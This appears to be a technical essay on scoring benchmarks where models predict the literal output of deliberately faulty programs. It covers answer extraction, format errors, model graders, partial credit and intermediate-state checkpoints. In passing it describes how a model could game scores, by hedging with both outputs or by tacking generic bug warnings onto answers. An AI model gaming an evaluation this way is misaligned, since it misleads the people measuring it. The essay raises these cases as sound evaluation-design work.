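When a model has to say what the faulty `sum_list` returns on `[4, 1, 7]` exactly as written, it may still reply "5 or 12", or give 12 and add that it fixed the loop. Evaluators should decide how to score such replies before they collect any, because a rule chosen afterwards could favour one model. This procedure covers them:

1. Extract the answer the reply commits to. If the model changes its mind, take the answer it settles on last.
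2. Put the answer into a standard form, so that `5`, "five" and "The function returns 5." count as the same value.
3. Compare it with both recorded outputs, 5 and 12.
4. Label it "literal" if it matches the literal output, "intended" if it matches the intended output, "other" if it is a different value, and "missing" if the reply commits to no answer.
5. Record separately whether the reply mentions the mistake.

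Only "literal" counts as correct here. If the prompt asked for the intended output, only "intended" would.

The standard form must not erase the difference between the two outputs. For example, if a function should strip the spaces around a word and its mutant leaves one at the end, a scorer that trims spaces would treat the two outputs as equal. The benchmark builder can catch this by also putting the recorded outputs through step 2 and checking that they still differ.

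### Five replies to the same question

The table compares the procedure with two cruder methods on five replies. One method pastes the whole reply after `assert sum_list([4, 1, 7]) ==` and runs the line. The other takes the last number in the reply.

| Reply | Pasted into the assertion | Last number | Label | Mentions the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "5" | Passes | 5 | Literal | No |
| "12" | Fails | 12 | Intended | No |
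| "5, though the loop seems to skip the last item" | Syntax error | 5 | Literal | Yes |
| "5 or 12" | Passes | 12 | Missing | No |
| "12, after fixing the loop" | Syntax error | 12 | Intended | Yes |

**"5"** counts as literal. This label describes only the answer. A bare number doesn't show whether the model worked it out or guessed, so evidence about the method has to come from other items.

An answer of "12" is scored as the intended output, even though the model may have traced the loop and miscounted. A scorer can't rule that out from one reply, so the controls for off-by-one errors check for it across many items.

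**"5, though the loop seems to skip the last item"** is scored as literal, with a mention. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a set of 1,000 short factual questions, uses a similar rule. Its grader, a language model, judges only the part of a reply that answers the question and ignores the rest unless it contradicts the reference answer. Haas and colleagues clarified this rule after grading each reply ten times with an older prompt and reading the replies on which the grades disagreed most. These included correct answers that added information or corrected the question.

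An annotated answer with the correct output deserves full credit even if the prompt asked for the value alone. In that case, the annotation is worth recording as a format error.

The answer "5 or 12" is scored as "missing" because it doesn't commit to one number. Haas and colleagues allow a reply to discuss several candidates if it commits to one in the end, and otherwise grade it as not attempted. *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (2025) is stricter and marks conflicting answers incorrect. Neither rule gives credit for a double answer, but scoring "5 or 12" as "other" would suggest a tracing error that the model may not have made.

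The objection to giving no credit is stronger for double answers. The model apparently found both outputs, and picking one at random would have been right half the time, so giving no credit rewards guessing over expressing uncertainty. Half credit would remove that incentive, but a model could then score 50% by listing both outputs for every item, without identifying which one the code returns. It seems better to give no credit and report how often each model gives double answers.

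The answer "5 as written, or 12 with the loop fixed" is labeled literal, because it matches each value to a version of the code and the question was about the code as written.

The answer **"12, after fixing the loop"** is scored as the intended output, and its mention of the fault is recorded separately to distinguish it from a bare 12. It counts as a reversion because the request ruled out repairs and the answer doesn't establish that the model traced the loop as written. The model may have been able to do so, but a reader can notice that `len(nums) - 1` looks wrong without working out what the loop returns.

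A mention of a fault should count only if it identifies the actual fault, because a model warned about possible mistakes may add "there may be a bug" to every answer. The rate of such remarks on the original programs, which have no planted fault, shows how common false alarms are.

### Format errors and missing answers

As the table shows, pasting an annotated answer into an assertion causes a syntax error, and a strict scorer would count the reply as a failure to execute the code. The outcome can depend on punctuation. `5  # skips the last item` passes because Python ignores everything after the `#`. "5 or 12" also passes, but it would pass whatever the function returned, because Python reads the line as "the function returns 5, or 12" and counts any nonzero number as true.

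Marking annotated answers wrong can produce the same effect that the benchmark is meant to measure. Suppose a model gives the correct literal output for every program but adds a remark about the fault in 20% of the mutants. A strict scorer gives it 100% on the originals, which have no fault to remark on, and 80% on the mutants. The 20-point gap suggests that the model has trouble with altered code, although it predicted every output correctly.

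Looser extraction leaves fewer replies unreadable but can pick the wrong number. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) tries several answer formats in order on a set of school mathematics problems and, if none fits, takes the last standalone number. Fewer than 0.1% of the replies remained unreadable, but that doesn't show that the extractor picked the right number in the rest. The last-number rule would turn "5, though the full sum is 12" into 12, and so record a reversion that never happened.

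A better solution is to require the answer in a fixed place and allow remarks outside it. Yang and colleagues asked models to put the completed assertion between a pair of answer tags.

Some models will still break the format. In the October 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, the prompt asked for a JSON object (a standard text format for data) with a single field holding the predicted output. The researchers planned 11,200 predictions, with these results:

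| Result | Replies |
|---|---|
| Required format, correct | 4,085 |
| Required format, wrong | 5,835 |
| Broken format, correct | 276 |
| Broken format, wrong | 955 |
| No reply | 49 |

Of the 11,151 replies, 1,231 (11.0%) did not follow the required format. Chen and colleagues extracted answers from these conservatively and gave credit for the 276 that were correct. Overall accuracy was 39.1%, and would have been 36.6% if every misformatted reply had been marked wrong.

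That difference is small, but the rate of format errors varied widely between models. With high reasoning, gpt-5.6-sol broke the format in 18 of 1,600 replies and qwen3.8-27b in 429 of 1,598. A strict rule could therefore have lowered qwen3.8-27b's score far more than gpt-5.6-sol's.

Formatting problems can lower scores much more on other benchmarks. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a contest on linguistics problems, light repairs to the format of replies raised a Claude Opus model's score from 61.0 to 75.1. Replies that needed no repairs kept their scores.

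*Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports a strict score as the main result and uses a lenient one to find out why replies failed. For output prediction, the lenient score is the better main result because the benchmark is meant to test tracing. The strict score still helps show how much of a gap comes from format.

Chen and colleagues scored the 49 missing replies both ways, leaving them out and counting them as wrong. Of these, 47 came from gpt-5.6-sol at its minimal reasoning setting, where accuracy was 25.2% with them left out and 24.5% with them counted as wrong. Even if all 47 had been correct, accuracy would have been only about 27.4%, so the missing replies make little difference to accuracy here. The researchers excluded only requests that failed or returned nothing, and they counted a reply with reasoning but no final answer as wrong.

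When more answers are missing, the choice between scoring only attempted questions and scoring all questions can reverse a ranking. On *SimpleQA Verified* in 2025, Claude Opus 4 answered 35.5% of the questions and GPT-4.1 answered 99.3%. Claude Opus 4 was right on 54.1% of the questions it attempted, compared with 40.1% for GPT-4.1, but on all questions Claude Opus 4 scored 19.2% and GPT-4.1 scored 39.8%.

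Declining to answer can be sensible in a test of factual recall such as *AA-Omniscience* (2025), where models are told that abstaining is better than being wrong. In output prediction, the prompt contains everything the model needs, so a reply without an answer should normally count as wrong. A failed connection should be treated differently, because it isn't evidence of the model's ability.

Evaluators can also cause missing answers by limiting the length of replies. In *Beyond the greenwash* (2026), a study of models' environmental decisions, about 95% of the replies from two reasoning models were unreadable because short limits cut the models off while they were still reasoning. The researchers then let the models finish and separately asked for the answer in a fixed format, with one follow-up question if that failed. This made between 96% and 100% of replies usable. The researchers also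 recorded how they obtained each answer.

In a test with two plausible answers, a model may reply "5 or 12." If the evaluator then asks which one it is, the model gets a second attempt and a hint that the choice matters. The first reply should therefore keep its label, and the answer to the follow-up should be recorded in a separate column.

### Language models as graders

Free-text replies are hard to parse with fixed rules, so many evaluators use another language model to grade them. One risk with faulty programs is that the grader may also treat 12 as the correct output of `sum_list`.

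Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether graders follow a reference answer that contradicts their own knowledge. They took factual questions, replaced the correct reference with a wrong one, and asked 13 models whether a candidate answer matched it. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about chance level, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The graders often rejected candidates that matched the reference. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement agreed with the grader's own belief, so the graders evidently understood the task.

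The literal output of a faulty program is correct, unlike those replacement references, but it can look just as wrong. A grader given the name `sum_list`, the list `[4, 1, 7]` and the reference 5 might mark a reply of 5 as incorrect. Lee and colleagues did not test programs, and their GPT-5 result suggests that the problem is smaller for stronger graders. Evaluators can avoid it by using the model only to extract the answer, which doesn't require either recorded output, and then comparing outputs with ordinary code.

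The extractor needs to be given the question along with the reply. In *Value Leakage* (2026), a model had to extract numerical estimates from replies, and it often refused to classify a reply that consisted only of a number. It had not been told that the question asked for a number of days. An extractor that is given only "5" could fail in the same way.

Extraction can be quite reliable. *LogicSkills* (2026) describes a check of 100 extracted answers to logic problems. GPT-4o flagged five as possibly unfaithful to the reply, and a person reviewed those and ten others. One was a clear error and one was ambiguous, which gives an accuracy of 98–99%, although nobody checked the other 85 by hand. The clear error occurred because the model revised its answer partway through and the extractor missed the change.

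A model might reply, "That gives 12. Wait, the loop stops before the 7, so 5." An extractor that returned 12 would score this successful trace as a reversion to the intended output. Manual checks should therefore focus on replies that contain both recorded outputs, since an extraction error there would change the label from literal to intended.

### Reversion as a share of errors

Once each answer has a label, an evaluator can calculate the proportion of a model's errors that are reversions. The figures below are for the mutants that Yang and colleagues tested. The first two columns of figures are percentages of all answers.

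| Model | Programs | Wrong | Reversions | Reversions as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | Common functions | 62.7% | 54.0% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | Sampled programs | 54.5% | 7.6% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | Common functions | 19.9% | 16.0% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | Sampled programs | 6.5% | 0.2% | 3% |

DeepSeek-Coder 33B failed on more than half of the mutants in each set. Accuracy alone would suggest that the two sets were similarly difficult for it, but its errors differed. On the common functions, most of its wrong answers were the familiar program's output, whereas on the sampled programs, which don't resemble any familiar program, most were some other value.

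GPT-4o made less than a third as many errors as the older model on mutants of the common functions. Most of its errors were still reversions, and their share was nearly as high as the older model's.

The 86% is approximate because it is calculated from two rates that cover slightly different sets of problems. Yang and colleagues excluded problems with Boolean outputs from the reversion rate but included them in accuracy. If a tenth of the common-function problems had Boolean outputs, the true share would be between about 78% and 92%, depending on how many of those the model got wrong. This doesn't affect the 14%, because every sampled program returns a list. With item-level labels, the evaluator can calculate the share directly by dividing the number of intended answers by the total number of intended and other answers on the same items.

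The share of errors that are reversions is unreliable when a model makes few errors. DeepSeek-R1 was wrong on 1.8% of the common-function mutants, and a third of those errors were reversions. But the set has at most 336 problems, so 1.8% is at most about six errors. The share also doesn't measure how often a model fails, so it should be reported alongside the reversion rate.

### Chance agreement

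Some wrong answers match the intended output by accident. If a mutant returns only `True` or `False`, like the altered prime test in La Malfa and colleagues, every wrong answer matches the intended output. The share of wrong answers counted as reversions is therefore always 100% and carries no information.

If a program has *k* possible outputs and wrong answers are spread evenly among the other *k* − 1, a fraction 1/(*k* − 1) of them will match the intended output. The binary search of a five-element list has six possible outputs, so the share expected by chance is 20%. If the observed share is *s* and the expected share is *c*, then (*s* − *c*)/(1 − *c*) estimates the fraction of errors that chance does not explain. With *s* at 50% and *c* at 20%, the estimate is 37.5%.

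Real errors are not spread evenly across possible answers. A model that mistraces `sum_list` is more likely to answer 6 or 8 than 900, and the intended output is usually among the plausible values. The original programs therefore provide a more realistic baseline. On the originals of the sampled programs, 7.0 of DeepSeek-Coder 33B's 54.2 points of error matched the mutant's output, a share of 13%. The share on the mutants was 14%, so ordinary tracing errors can explain nearly all of it. On the original common functions, the share was 28%, from far fewer errors, but still well below the 86% on their mutants.

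A benchmark can also record a decoy, a wrong value that is about as easy to reach by accident as the intended output. For `sum_list([4, 1, 7])`, where the intended output is 12, the decoy could be 8, which the function would return if it skipped the first element. If a model gives the intended output sixty times and the decoy five times over many such items, probably only a few of the sixty were accidents.

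### Paired tests and error margins

Items in a benchmark differ in difficulty, and much of that variation cancels out when two models answer the same ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends taking the difference between the two scores on each item and calculating the standard error from those differences. For models A and B, whose scores have a correlation *r* across items, the result is

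SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2*r* · SE(A) · SE(B))

If both standard errors are 3 points and *r* is 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 3 points. Without pairing it would be 4.2.

According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), an unpaired comparison on HumanEval, a small benchmark with 164 problems, can detect only differences of about 11 points or more between models that solve about half the problems. Pairing reduces this minimum to 8 points, and averaging over many answers to each problem reduces it further, to between 2 and 4.

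How much averaging helps depends on the temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. On CRUXEval, Wang found that most of the noise came from the choice of items at a temperature of 0.2 and from variation between answers at 0.8. Averaging repeated answers reduces only the second kind of noise. Yang and colleagues took five answers per problem but used 0.2 for most of their models, so the repetition probably helped less than it would have at 0.8. Lowering the temperature is not a good way to reduce noise because, as Miller points out, it changes the model's behaviour and can just move the variation from answers to items.

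The same method applies to matched pairs. If a model reverts in three of five answers to a mutant and in none of five answers to the original, the difference for that problem is 0.6. The average of these differences over all problems is the overall difference in reversion, and their spread gives its standard error.

For single answers, a paired test uses only the items where the result changed. Chen and colleagues compared 2,397 pairs of answers about the same Python programs, each pair covering a shorter-running and a longer-running input. In 528 pairs, only the answer for the shorter-running input was correct, and in 147, only the answer for the longer-running input was correct. If the longer-running input made no difference, the two numbers should be about equal.

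Subtracting 147 from 528 and dividing by 2,397 gives a drop of 15.9 points. The pairs come from only 314 programs, each tested with seven model settings, and one program appears with 30 different pairs of inputs. Chen and colleagues therefore resampled whole programs, keeping all the answers about a program together, and obtained a 95% interval from 12.1 to 20.1. This is twice as wide as the interval from about 13.9 to 17.9 that would result from treating every pair as independent.

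The program with 30 pairs of inputs, a routine from the NetworkX library, had an outsized effect on the drop because the models got almost none of its cases right on either input. Without that program, the drop was 17.3 points, with an interval from 14.0 to 20.8.

Benchmarks of faulty programs need the same treatment, because they tend to reuse each program many times. Suppose a benchmark has 100 functions with three inputs each, and a model reverts on 16% of the 300 items. If the items were independent, the standard error would be 2.1 points. If the model always reverts on either all three of a function's inputs or none, there are effectively only 100 observations, and the standard error is 3.7 points. The actual standard error will usually be somewhere in between. Miller found that grouping questions by passage tripled the standard error on one reading test that asks many questions about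 each passage.

The group should contain everything derived from one program, including its mutants, renamed copies, inputs, repeated answers and alternative wordings of the question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) groups paraphrases this way, resampling whole questions because answers to different versions of a question are not independent.

*evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, resamples groups in this way and also corrects for the number of comparisons. Ten models make 45 possible pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold about two pairs would appear to differ even if all ten models were equally good. The correction covers every pair, including those an evaluator might leave out of the published table.

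## Partial credit and intermediate values

Scoring so far has treated each answer as entirely right or wrong, so a list of fifty numbers with one mistake scores the same as a list with fifty mistakes. Partial credit seems fairer and could distinguish between models that rarely get a long output exactly right. But on faulty programs, the usual methods of awarding it favour the intended output over the literal one.

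### Edit similarity

This function should return the first `n` entries of the two times table, but its loop stops one step early:

```python
def two_times_table(n):
    result = []
    for i in range(1, n):
        result.append(2 * i)
    return result

two_times_table(5)
```

The literal output is `[2, 4, 6, 8]` and the intended output is `[2, 4, 6, 8, 10]`. Edit similarity, a common form of partial credit, counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the answer into the reference. It divides that count by the length of the longer list and subtracts the result from 1.

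| Answer | Likely source | Edits | Edit similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[2, 4, 6, 8]` | A correct trace | 0 | 1.00 |
| `[2, 4, 6, 8, 10]` | The function's name | 1 | 0.80 |
| `[2, 4, 7, 8]` | A trace with one slip | 1 | 0.75 |

A model that ignored the loop bound scores higher than one that followed it but got a single product wrong. This holds for lists of any length. If the literal output has *n* elements and the intended output has *n* + 1, the intended answer scores *n*/(*n* + 1), and the literal answer with one wrong element scores (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is lower. If the faulty loop runs one step too long instead, the two answers score the same.

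The comparison gets worse when an arithmetic error carries forward. Suppose a function should return the running totals of `[3, 1, 4, 1, 5]` but stops early and returns `[3, 4, 8, 9]`. A model that traces the loop but adds 3 and 1 and gets 5 will answer `[3, 5, 9, 10]`, for a similarity of 0.25. The intended output, `[3, 4, 8, 9, 14]`, gets 0.80.

Credit for approximate values can also fail to separate the literal output from the intended one. *CodeSense* tests whether models can predict a rough category for a value when the exact one is hard to work out, on the grounds that some programming tasks need only that. For the faulty `sum_list`, a category such as "positive integer" would cover both 5 and 12.

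### Credit where the two outputs differ

The intended answer scores 0.80 because it shares four elements with the literal output. Those elements can't show which program the model followed, so a scorer can ignore them and look only at the positions where the outputs differ. If *D* is the set of those positions, the credit is the fraction of positions in *D* where the answer matches the literal output. The literal output then always scores 1 and the intended output 0.

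For `two_times_table(5)`, the literal and intended outputs differ only at the fifth position, where the literal list has already ended and the intended list has a 10. Any answer with fewer than five elements therefore gets full credit, including `[2, 4, 7, 8]`, `[2, 4, 6]` and an empty list. This credit measures agreement with the literal output only where the two outputs differ, so a wrong answer can still get full credit.

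Counting matches with each output makes the measure more informative. Suppose a sorting function has a mutant that sorts in descending order, with `[9, 7, 5, 3, 1]` as its literal output and `[1, 3, 5, 7, 9]` as the intended one. These differ at four positions. At those positions, the answer `[9, 7, 5, 1, 3]` matches the literal output twice, the intended output never, and neither output twice. That looks like a mostly successful trace with a mistake near the end.

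The `slice` mutant returns `[40, 50]` instead of `[30, 40, 50]`. The missing 30 shifts the other elements, so the outputs differ at every position even though only one element is missing. Aligning the lists before comparing them fixes this case, but repeated values can make the alignment ambiguous. If the intended output is `[5, 5, 5]` and the program returns `[5, 5]`, any of the three 5s could be the missing one. Comparing elements also doesn't help when a function returns a single number or a Boolean, which has no parts to compare.

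Partial credit may also apply to few wrong answers. In *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?*, Taherkhani, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) asked models 480 questions about the execution of tests in 12 large Python projects. GPT-5.4 did best, with 37.7% correct. The researchers read its 299 wrong answers and judged only 5% to be near misses, with a few wrong elements or a small numerical error. Another 2% were right but in the wrong structure. Short functions may produce more near misses than whole projects do, but exact match should remain the main score, with the counts at differing positions used to diagnose errors.

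### Questions about the steps in between

A benchmark can include questions about the values a function computes on the way to its result. *Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) does this with REval, which runs programs from two code-writing benchmarks and records each line executed and each variable's value. REval has four kinds of question, which the table adapts to `sum_list([4, 1, 7])`, where the loop body is the line `total += nums[i]`.

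| Task | Question | Faulty version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Does the loop body run? | Yes | Yes |
| Program state | What is `total` after the body runs twice? | 5 | 5 |
| Next line | Which line follows the body? | The loop header | The loop header |
| Output | What does the function return? | 5 | 12 |

REval tested 15 models released in 2023 and early 2024. These are some of its results:

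| Model | Coverage | Program state | Next line | Output | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 34B | 61.5% | 47.5% | 29.2% | 65.9% | 11.8 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 61.8% | 51.6% | 48.6% | 60.7% | 20.6 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 88.4% | 71.4% | 57.7% | 82.6% | 42.5 |
| Average of 15 models | 61.0% | 35.6% | 19.4% | 61.8% | 10.3 |

One next-line question used a function that finds the largest prime factor of 15. GPT-3.5-Turbo and CodeLlama 34B predicted that the function would return right after the line that updates `largest`. Execution instead goes back to the loop header, because the update happens at 3 and 5 and the loop continues to 15. The code seems meant to return the value as soon as it finds it, so this error may be a minor case of answering with the intended output, even though the program has no bug.

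The consistency score is a form of partial credit meant to exclude lucky guesses. It takes the four tasks in the order of the table and gives 1 point if all are right, ½ if only the last is wrong, ¼ if only the last two are wrong, and ⅛ if only coverage is right. Any other pattern gets 0. A model that predicts the output correctly but gets an earlier task wrong therefore receives no credit for the output.

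The rule assumes that each task requires the knowledge tested by the one before it. The averages cast some doubt on that, since models got 61.8% of outputs right but only 19.4% of next lines. A model may also misjudge a line that doesn't affect the output.

Partial credit has a more serious problem on mutants. In the `sum_list` example, the first three answers are the same for the faulty and repaired versions. A model that traces the repaired loop answers all three correctly, gives 12 as the output, and still gets half a point. Intermediate questions can therefore repeat the flaw of edit similarity by rewarding steps that both programs share. Full traces have the same flaw. A model that lists the running totals as 0, 4, 5 and 12 gets every value of the faulty run right and adds one that never occurs.

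### Right outputs with wrong states

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CoRE*, looked for models that predict outputs correctly but get intermediate values wrong. They collected 255 correct implementations of 60 programming problems and wrote 243 questions about intermediate values, choosing steps where a model was likely to make mistakes. The first column of figures below gives the share of problems on which a model predicted every output correctly for every implementation. The other columns give the average share of intermediate questions it answered correctly.

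| Model | All outputs, answering at once | Intermediate values, answering at once | Intermediate values, with written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.6% | 19.0% | 64.9% |
| o3 | 83.5% | 9.7% | 67.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 41.8% | 27.7% | 64.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 65.9% | 62.4% | 64.2% |
| Claude 3.7 | 12.1% | 61.9% | 63.0% |

Gao and colleagues call GPT-5's pattern "superficial execution", meaning that it reached the right output without following the steps. Other results in the table make this interpretation doubtful. Claude 3.7 did far worse than GPT-5 on outputs but answered three times as many intermediate questions, and it would be odd for the weaker model to follow execution that much better. When the prompt asked for written steps, all five models scored within five points of one another, so the gap under the direct prompt could come from how the models responded to it, such as the form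 of their answers. The paper prints its prompts for output prediction but not the one for the intermediate questions, so readers can't check this.

Taherkhani and colleagues provide better evidence that following the path and tracking the values are separate skills. GPT-5.4 correctly answered 69.6% of their questions about the path through a single function but 48.1% of those about variables and objects in a single test. In some of the errors they inspected, the model followed the correct loop body and then reported a value from an earlier iteration. Its accuracy was 6.8% on questions about which assignment supplied the value used at each later point.

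### One program, two inputs and two checkpoints

The October 2026 study by Chen and colleagues tests final outputs and intermediate values on the same programs. It has 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs: 318 cases from hard LiveCodeBench problems, 22 from another contest collection, 30 textbook algorithms, and 30 inputs for one routine from the NetworkX library. Each case has four tasks. Two require the final output of the same source code, one on an input that produces a shorter run and the other on an input that produces a longer run. The other two use the longer-running input and add a checkpoint, where the program prints selected variables and stops. One checkpoint is inside a loop and the other is immediately after it.

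One case comes from a contest problem about strings of zeros and ones. This is the central loop, condensed and with its variables renamed:

```python
for bit in bits:
    if bit == '0':
        new_zeros, new_ones = 1, zeros + ones
    else:
        new_zeros, new_ones = ones, zeros + 1
    total += new_ones
    zeros, ones = new_zeros, new_ones
```

`zeros`, `ones` and `total` start at 0, and the program prints `total` at the end. The shorter input, `00110`, takes five iterations and gives 9. The longer input repeats `01` 501 times and gives 251502. The first checkpoint comes after 501 of the 1,002 iterations, when `total` is 63250 and `ones` and `new_ones` are both 500. After the loop, `total` is 251502 and `ones` and `new_ones` are both 2.

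The models answered each task in a new session. The table gives accuracy over the replies received.

| Model and reasoning setting | Output, shorter run | Output, longer run | State inside the loop | State after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-sol, high | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| gpt-5.6-sol, minimal | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, high | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
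| deepseek-v4-pro, off | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| glm-5.3, high | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| qwen3.8-27b, high | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| qwen3.8-27b, off | 12.2% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The four high-reasoning settings score within 11 points of one another on the shorter runs but are 49 points apart on the state inside the loop, so checkpoints distinguish models that short outputs hardly separate. For the same four settings on Python programs, 339 of 1,372 pairs went from correct to wrong with the longer input, and 26 went from wrong to correct.

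Chen and colleagues warn that their gaps do not isolate the effect of trace length, so the gaps do not by themselves show that models lose track as a run gets longer. A different input can also send the program down different branches, produce larger numbers and lengthen the answer. The state tasks also add checkpoint code and require several values in JSON. After adjusting for task type, model and program source, the researchers found no evidence that having more state to track, summed over the run, made errors more likely. They recommend that future benchmarks keep the branch decisions fixed while increasing the repeated work.

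All-or-nothing scoring of the state may also account for part of the drop. If a state has three variables and errors in them are independent, a model with 87% accuracy on each will get the whole state right only 66% of the time. In the contest example, the final output is one of the three variables in the state after the loop, so a model could predict the output correctly and still fail the state task by getting `ones` wrong.

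A correct state also doesn't prove that the model went through every iteration. On the repeated `01` input, `new_ones` is soon 2 after every even-numbered iteration and one less than the iteration number after every odd one. Summing that pattern gives both 63250 and 251502 with little work. Chen and colleagues point out that their scores can't distinguish step-by-step simulation from using such a formula or recognising the algorithm. In a benchmark of faulty programs, a formula is a problem only if the model derives it from the program that the code resembles instead of from the code as written.

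They also ran a small pilot in which gpt-5.6-sol received a correct rule about each of 12 difficult programs. It answered 26 of 36 attempts correctly with the rule and 24 without it. When the prompt asked for a visible rationale, it answered 24 correctly with or without the rule. Some rationales stated the rule correctly but then contained errors in the arithmetic or in copying the input.

### Whether written reasoning shows execution

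If a model writes out its steps, an evaluator can read them instead of asking about checkpoints. Abdollahi and colleagues did this in December 2025 with four reasoning models (o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet). The models predicted what 427 programs would do on 12 inputs each, including edge cases and invalid inputs, and were right 85% to 98% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of input. The researchers then sorted the failures on valid inputs into nine categories.

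Nearly half of the roughly 1,400 failures were computation errors, which include mistakes in arithmetic, type conversion and counting. In one, Gemini counted a list of 50 `a`s and 50 `b`s as 48 + 48 = 96 elements, a larger error than the off-by-one controls allow for. Indexing errors made up about 9% of failures. In about 8%, the model skipped statements, such as updates inside a loop.

About another 8% were failures to report the computed result. Gemini worked through one program correctly, reached `"aaayyyaba"`, and then gave `"aaayyyaab"` as its answer. On a mutant, a model might trace the code to 5 and then report 12. An accuracy score would count that as a failure to follow the code, but the written steps would show that the model had computed the literal output before giving a different answer.

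A correct account of what the code does is weaker evidence. *CodeReasoner* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) examined 50 wrong answers by Qwen2.5-7B on CRUXEval. In 47, the model had understood the program but made a mistake while simulating it. One program changes letters while the string contains an `a`. The model described this accurately, then claimed that `'biec'` contains an `a` and simulated a loop that the program skips. When a program is faulty, understanding its purpose is also what lets a model produce the intended output, so an evaluator should give no credit for a good summary.

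Both studies looked only at wrong answers, so they don't measure how often models reach right outputs through wrong steps. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's readers did examine correct answers, and found flawed reasoning mainly in small, older models. In a mathematics example from *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a model adds 7 to the wrong quantity but still gets the right answer, because the right and wrong quantities are both 0. The same can happen in code whenever two variables hold equal values. Inputs that produce distinct values at each step make this less likely.

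Evaluators have to judge the answer and the steps separately to catch these cases. The annotators in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), which includes physics problems, did this by marking the earliest false statement in a solution, even if the model later corrected it or it didn't affect the result. For a program, a recorded execution can replace much of this judgement because it contains the true value of every variable after every line.

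Checking only whether each step is true misses some errors. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) found that 67.1% of failed solutions to school mathematics problems contained no false equation. Many carried out the wrong plan correctly. A similar error for the faulty `sum_list` would be "4 + 1 = 5, 5 + 7 = 12". Both equations are true, but the program never performs the second addition. An evaluator can catch this only by comparing the steps with what the program did.

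When a model's written reasoning matches the recorded execution through the changed part of a mutated program, that is good evidence that the model worked out those values from the code, though it doesn't prove that its internal computation followed the same steps. Reasoning that skips straight to the answer isn't evidence either way, because a model can trace a short loop without writing it down.

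### Where to put a checkpoint in a mutant

A checkpoint in a mutant is most useful just after the first step at which the run departs from the original's. This function should count everyone aged 18 or over, but the mutation has turned `>=` into `>`:

```python
def count_adults(ages):
    count = 0
    for age in ages:
        if age > 18:
            count += 1
    return count

count_adults([30, 17, 18, 40, 12, 25])
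```

| `count` after the age | 30 | 17 | 18 | 40 | 12 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Mutant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Before the third age, the two programs have the same state, so a question about it can't show which one the model is following. After the third age, the literal program's value is 1 and the original's value is 2. Any later checkpoint would separate them too, but each extra age gives the model another chance to miscount. A checkpoint halfway through the loop, like the one in the contest example, could easily come before the programs diverge.

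A script can find where the two programs diverge by running both on the same input and comparing their variables at the end of each iteration until they differ. Comparing whole iterations is easier than comparing single lines, because the two runs execute different lines once they take different branches.

It helps to ask about the step before the departure as well, as a check on ordinary tracing. The three answers then suggest where a model went wrong:

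| After 17 | After 18 | Output | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | The model followed the mutant |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | It missed or misread the changed comparison |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | It followed the change, then slipped or gave the intended output |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | It had already miscounted before the change |

The second row doesn't show whether the model misread the symbol or assumed the usual rule. Asking the same questions about the original program helps distinguish the two, as it does for final outputs.

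Only the question after the two programs diverge should count towards a score for following the mutant. Averaging it with the question before would again give credit for steps the programs share.

Checkpoints can also make an item usable when both versions of a program give the same final output. If `count_adults` returned only whether there were more than two adults, both versions would return `True` on this input, but their counts after the third age would still differ. Because the count can take several values, a wrong answer would not automatically match the original version's count.

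Questions about intermediate values add little when the fault comes at the very end of the run. The faulty `sum_list` diverges from the repaired version when it leaves the loop early, and at that point the value of `total` is already the output. A version that skips the first element would diverge in the first iteration, leaving much of the run to ask about.

A question about the third age may draw attention to the odd comparison. Each question should therefore have its own conversation, and some should be about steps unrelated to the fault. The October study adds code that prints the state and stops, which makes the program longer, so that code has to appear in both versions. *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (2025) instead puts placeholders for loop variables and branch decisions in the comments, which doesn't change the program's behaviour.

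An evaluator can ask a model trained as a debugger for an intermediate value by giving it a debugger command. The 32-billion-parameter model that Beck and colleagues trained can jump to a chosen line and predict the variables there with over 90% accuracy. The command stops at the next visit to the line, so to get the third age in `count_adults`, an evaluator would have to place the breakpoint on the `if`, issue the command three times, and then step once more to see the result of the comparison.
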